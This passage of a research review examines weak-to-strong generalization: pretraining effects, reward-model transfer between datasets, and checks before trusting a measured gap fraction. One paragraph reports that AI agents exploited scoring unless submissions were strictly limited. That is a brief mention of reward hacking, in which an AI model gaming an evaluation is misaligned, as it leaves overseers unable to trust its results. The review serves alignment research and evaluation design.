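Burns and colleagues also stress that their models had probably seen many of the test questions in pretraining, a difference from the target task that may have made the knowledge unusually easy to elicit. They expect this to matter more for prompting than for fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the model has seen similar text before. So a gap fraction measured by prompting with a few worked examples may be a poorer guide to the target task than one measured by fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues had not tested this.

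Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of why pretraining matters. In their simplified model, learning a concept means moving the student's parameters towards an ideal point. Let r be the distance to that point, μ the strength of the pull towards it, and φ a limit on how much the supervisor's bias distorts the pull. If the student starts close enough to the ideal point, the net pull towards it is at least

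μr² − φr

This is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ. The student is therefore sure to improve until it gets within that distance, after which the supervisor's bias can stop its progress. Pretraining brings the student close enough for this to work.

Without pretraining, the strong model in this theory fails to learn a hard concept even from correct labels and performs worse than the weak supervisor. The ceiling is then below the floor, so the gap fraction is no longer useful. The theory covers a very simple kind of model, and other theoretical work has found cases where students can beat their supervisors without pretraining.

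Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of copies of open language models saved at different stages of pretraining. Early copies failed to outperform their supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition between them. This makes it risky to assume that elicitation gets only slightly harder on an unfamiliar task. If pretraining has taught a model very little about the target concept, the model could still fail to outperform its supervisor on that task, whatever its PGR on familiar questions. The results on easy and hard training data also showed a decline as the difference in difficulty grew.

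### Reward models on new datasets

Researchers can measure how much a change of domain matters when they have an answer key for both domains. A May 2026 study, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, using three preference datasets for each quality. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion. The researchers trained on one dataset at a time, then tested on that dataset and on the other two for the same quality, which gave 24 transfers between datasets in total.

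They compared plain training and the confidence loss with two other methods. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on stated principles, and the weak model then picks the label. ANCHOR, their own method, penalises the student when its internal activations move far from those of the pretrained model. The table gives each method's average shortfall from the ceiling, in percentage points:

| Method | Same dataset | New dataset | Part due to weak labels | Part due to the new dataset |
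|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 | 5.22 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 | 5.22 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 | 5.22 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 | 5.22 |

The last column is the shortfall on new datasets minus the part the researchers attribute to weak labels. It is the same for every method because a strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset also falls short by this amount. With plain training, the change of dataset therefore accounts for about 82% of the shortfall and the weak labels for 18%.

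Whether the gap fraction rises or falls on a new dataset depends on the ceiling. With plain training, students beat their supervisors by an average of about 1.2 points on the original datasets, which was 54% of the gap. On the new datasets, they beat them by about 2.4 points:

- If the ceiling model learned from correct labels for the new dataset, it is 6.37 points above the student, and the fraction is 2.4/8.8, or about 28%.
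- If the ceiling model learned from correct labels for the original dataset, it is only 1.15 points above the student, and the fraction is 2.4/3.6, or about 68%.

The 68% means that correct labels on the original dataset wouldn't have helped much more than weak ones. But the student is still far from what training on the new dataset would have achieved, as the 28% shows. On a target task, the second ceiling model can't be trained because there are no correct labels. A researcher who reports the first kind of fraction should say that it excludes whatever the model loses by changing domain.

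The study can't show why the new datasets were harder, because they differed in their prompts, the style of the replies and how people labelled them. Some of the 5.22 points may reflect people disagreeing about what makes a reply better, in which case the student may not have become any worse at judging replies.

The original fractions were also a poor guide to which method would transfer best. When the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, plain training had a PGR of 32% and the confidence loss had one of −40%. On the two new datasets, the student from plain training beat its supervisor by 1.5 and 4.8 points, while the student trained with the confidence loss beat it by 8.1 and 7.6. In another case, a student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% because the original gap was less than a tenth of a point. That student did slightly worse than its supervisor on one of the new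 datasets.

The direction of the effect was more stable than its size. With plain training, the student beat its supervisor in 22 of the 24 transfers. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that a student will usually beat its supervisor on related data than they are for any particular fraction.

### Whether a general method would open up other tasks

Anthropic argues that agents could develop a weak-to-strong method on tasks where their results can be scored, and that researchers could then use it on tasks without answer keys. If the method worked across many domains, it could help train AI systems to judge things that are harder to grade, such as Claude's ability to scope research projects.

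This argument doesn't require PGR to be the same on every task. A student that reliably judged research plans better than its human supervisors would be useful even if it closed only 30% of the gap. The idea is also more plausible because at least one method transferred from chat to maths.

However, nobody has shown that a method is general enough for its measured fraction to apply to a task that cannot be scored. Maths and code have definite answers that a computer can often check, and the chat task had a large supply of human preferences. All three also involve choosing between two answers. Moving from these tasks to planning a research project is a much bigger change than moving from chat to maths, and one of the two methods failed on code. The trial on Sonnet 4 showed no clear gain even though it stayed with chat preferences.

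Researchers would also need a way to tell whether the method had worked on research plans. If they used it to train an AI judge and it failed, the judge's own scores might not reveal the failure. Canavan and colleagues similarly warn that unsupervised methods could fail unnoticed when used to look for misconduct that people would miss, and checking the result would be just as difficult for research plans.

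Bowkis and colleagues propose training agents in different ways and then testing them on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. The agents couldn't have memorised the results, and using older models would make more solved problems available. This would still be a test task, and people would have to be right about which solutions are correct, but it is much closer to judging research than maths questions are.

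The evidence so far supports using automated search to find promising methods and then testing them on tasks like these, but a high PGR on chat is not yet enough reason to use a method to train judges for research plans.

### Checks before using a measured fraction

Researchers should keep at least one dataset untouched until they have finished choosing and tuning the method. They can use it for the final test only once. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so they needed another test for the chosen method. They used the Petri audits and made no choices based on those results.

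Evaluators should also fix in advance how many times anyone may score a method. If 10 equally good methods each have a PGR with a standard error of 0.05, the best measured score will be about 0.08 too high on average. With 100 methods, it will be about 0.13 too high. These figures assume independent errors, but they give a rough idea of how much to discount the winner's score. The limit may have to be very strict for AI agents, since Wen and colleagues found that only limits as low as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours prevented agents from exploiting the scoring.

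Testing in several domains shows how much the fraction varies. If the target task were drawn at random from the same family as n test tasks, the chance that it would have the lowest fraction of them all would be 1/(n + 1). With only two new tasks tested, maths and code, there would be a one-in-three chance of a result below the 0.47 measured on code. Researchers would need 19 test tasks to reduce that chance to 5%.

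Even that would be optimistic, because the target task isn't chosen at random. Researchers care about it because people can't judge it, whereas somebody could obtain the answers to every test task. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies how many stated requirements a learner must see before it does well on the rest, which is a more general version of this problem. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the observed requirements relate to the unobserved ones. It therefore helps to choose test domains that differ in the ways the target might, such as who supervises, how hard the questions are and how much of the subject appeared in pretraining.

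Before each transfer, the researchers should write down the fraction they expect and a range around it. Similarly, *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) fixed three hypotheses before its runs about how well two coding agents' improvements would hold up on held-out data. Two of the runs had almost the same error on the data they optimised on, at 0.044 and 0.045, but their errors on the held-out data were 0.080 and 0.588. Without a prediction made beforehand, either result would have been easy to explain afterwards.

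After several transfers, the errors in these predictions show how wide the range for the target task should be. If a group's predictions for tasks with known answers are often wrong by 0.3, it has no basis for claiming that the fraction on the target lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The group can also predict things that can be measured without correct answers, such as how often the student will disagree with its human supervisors. The rate of disagreement limits the possible gain. If the student agrees with them far more often than predicted, it may be copying their mistakes, and the group shouldn't apply the fraction from the test task.
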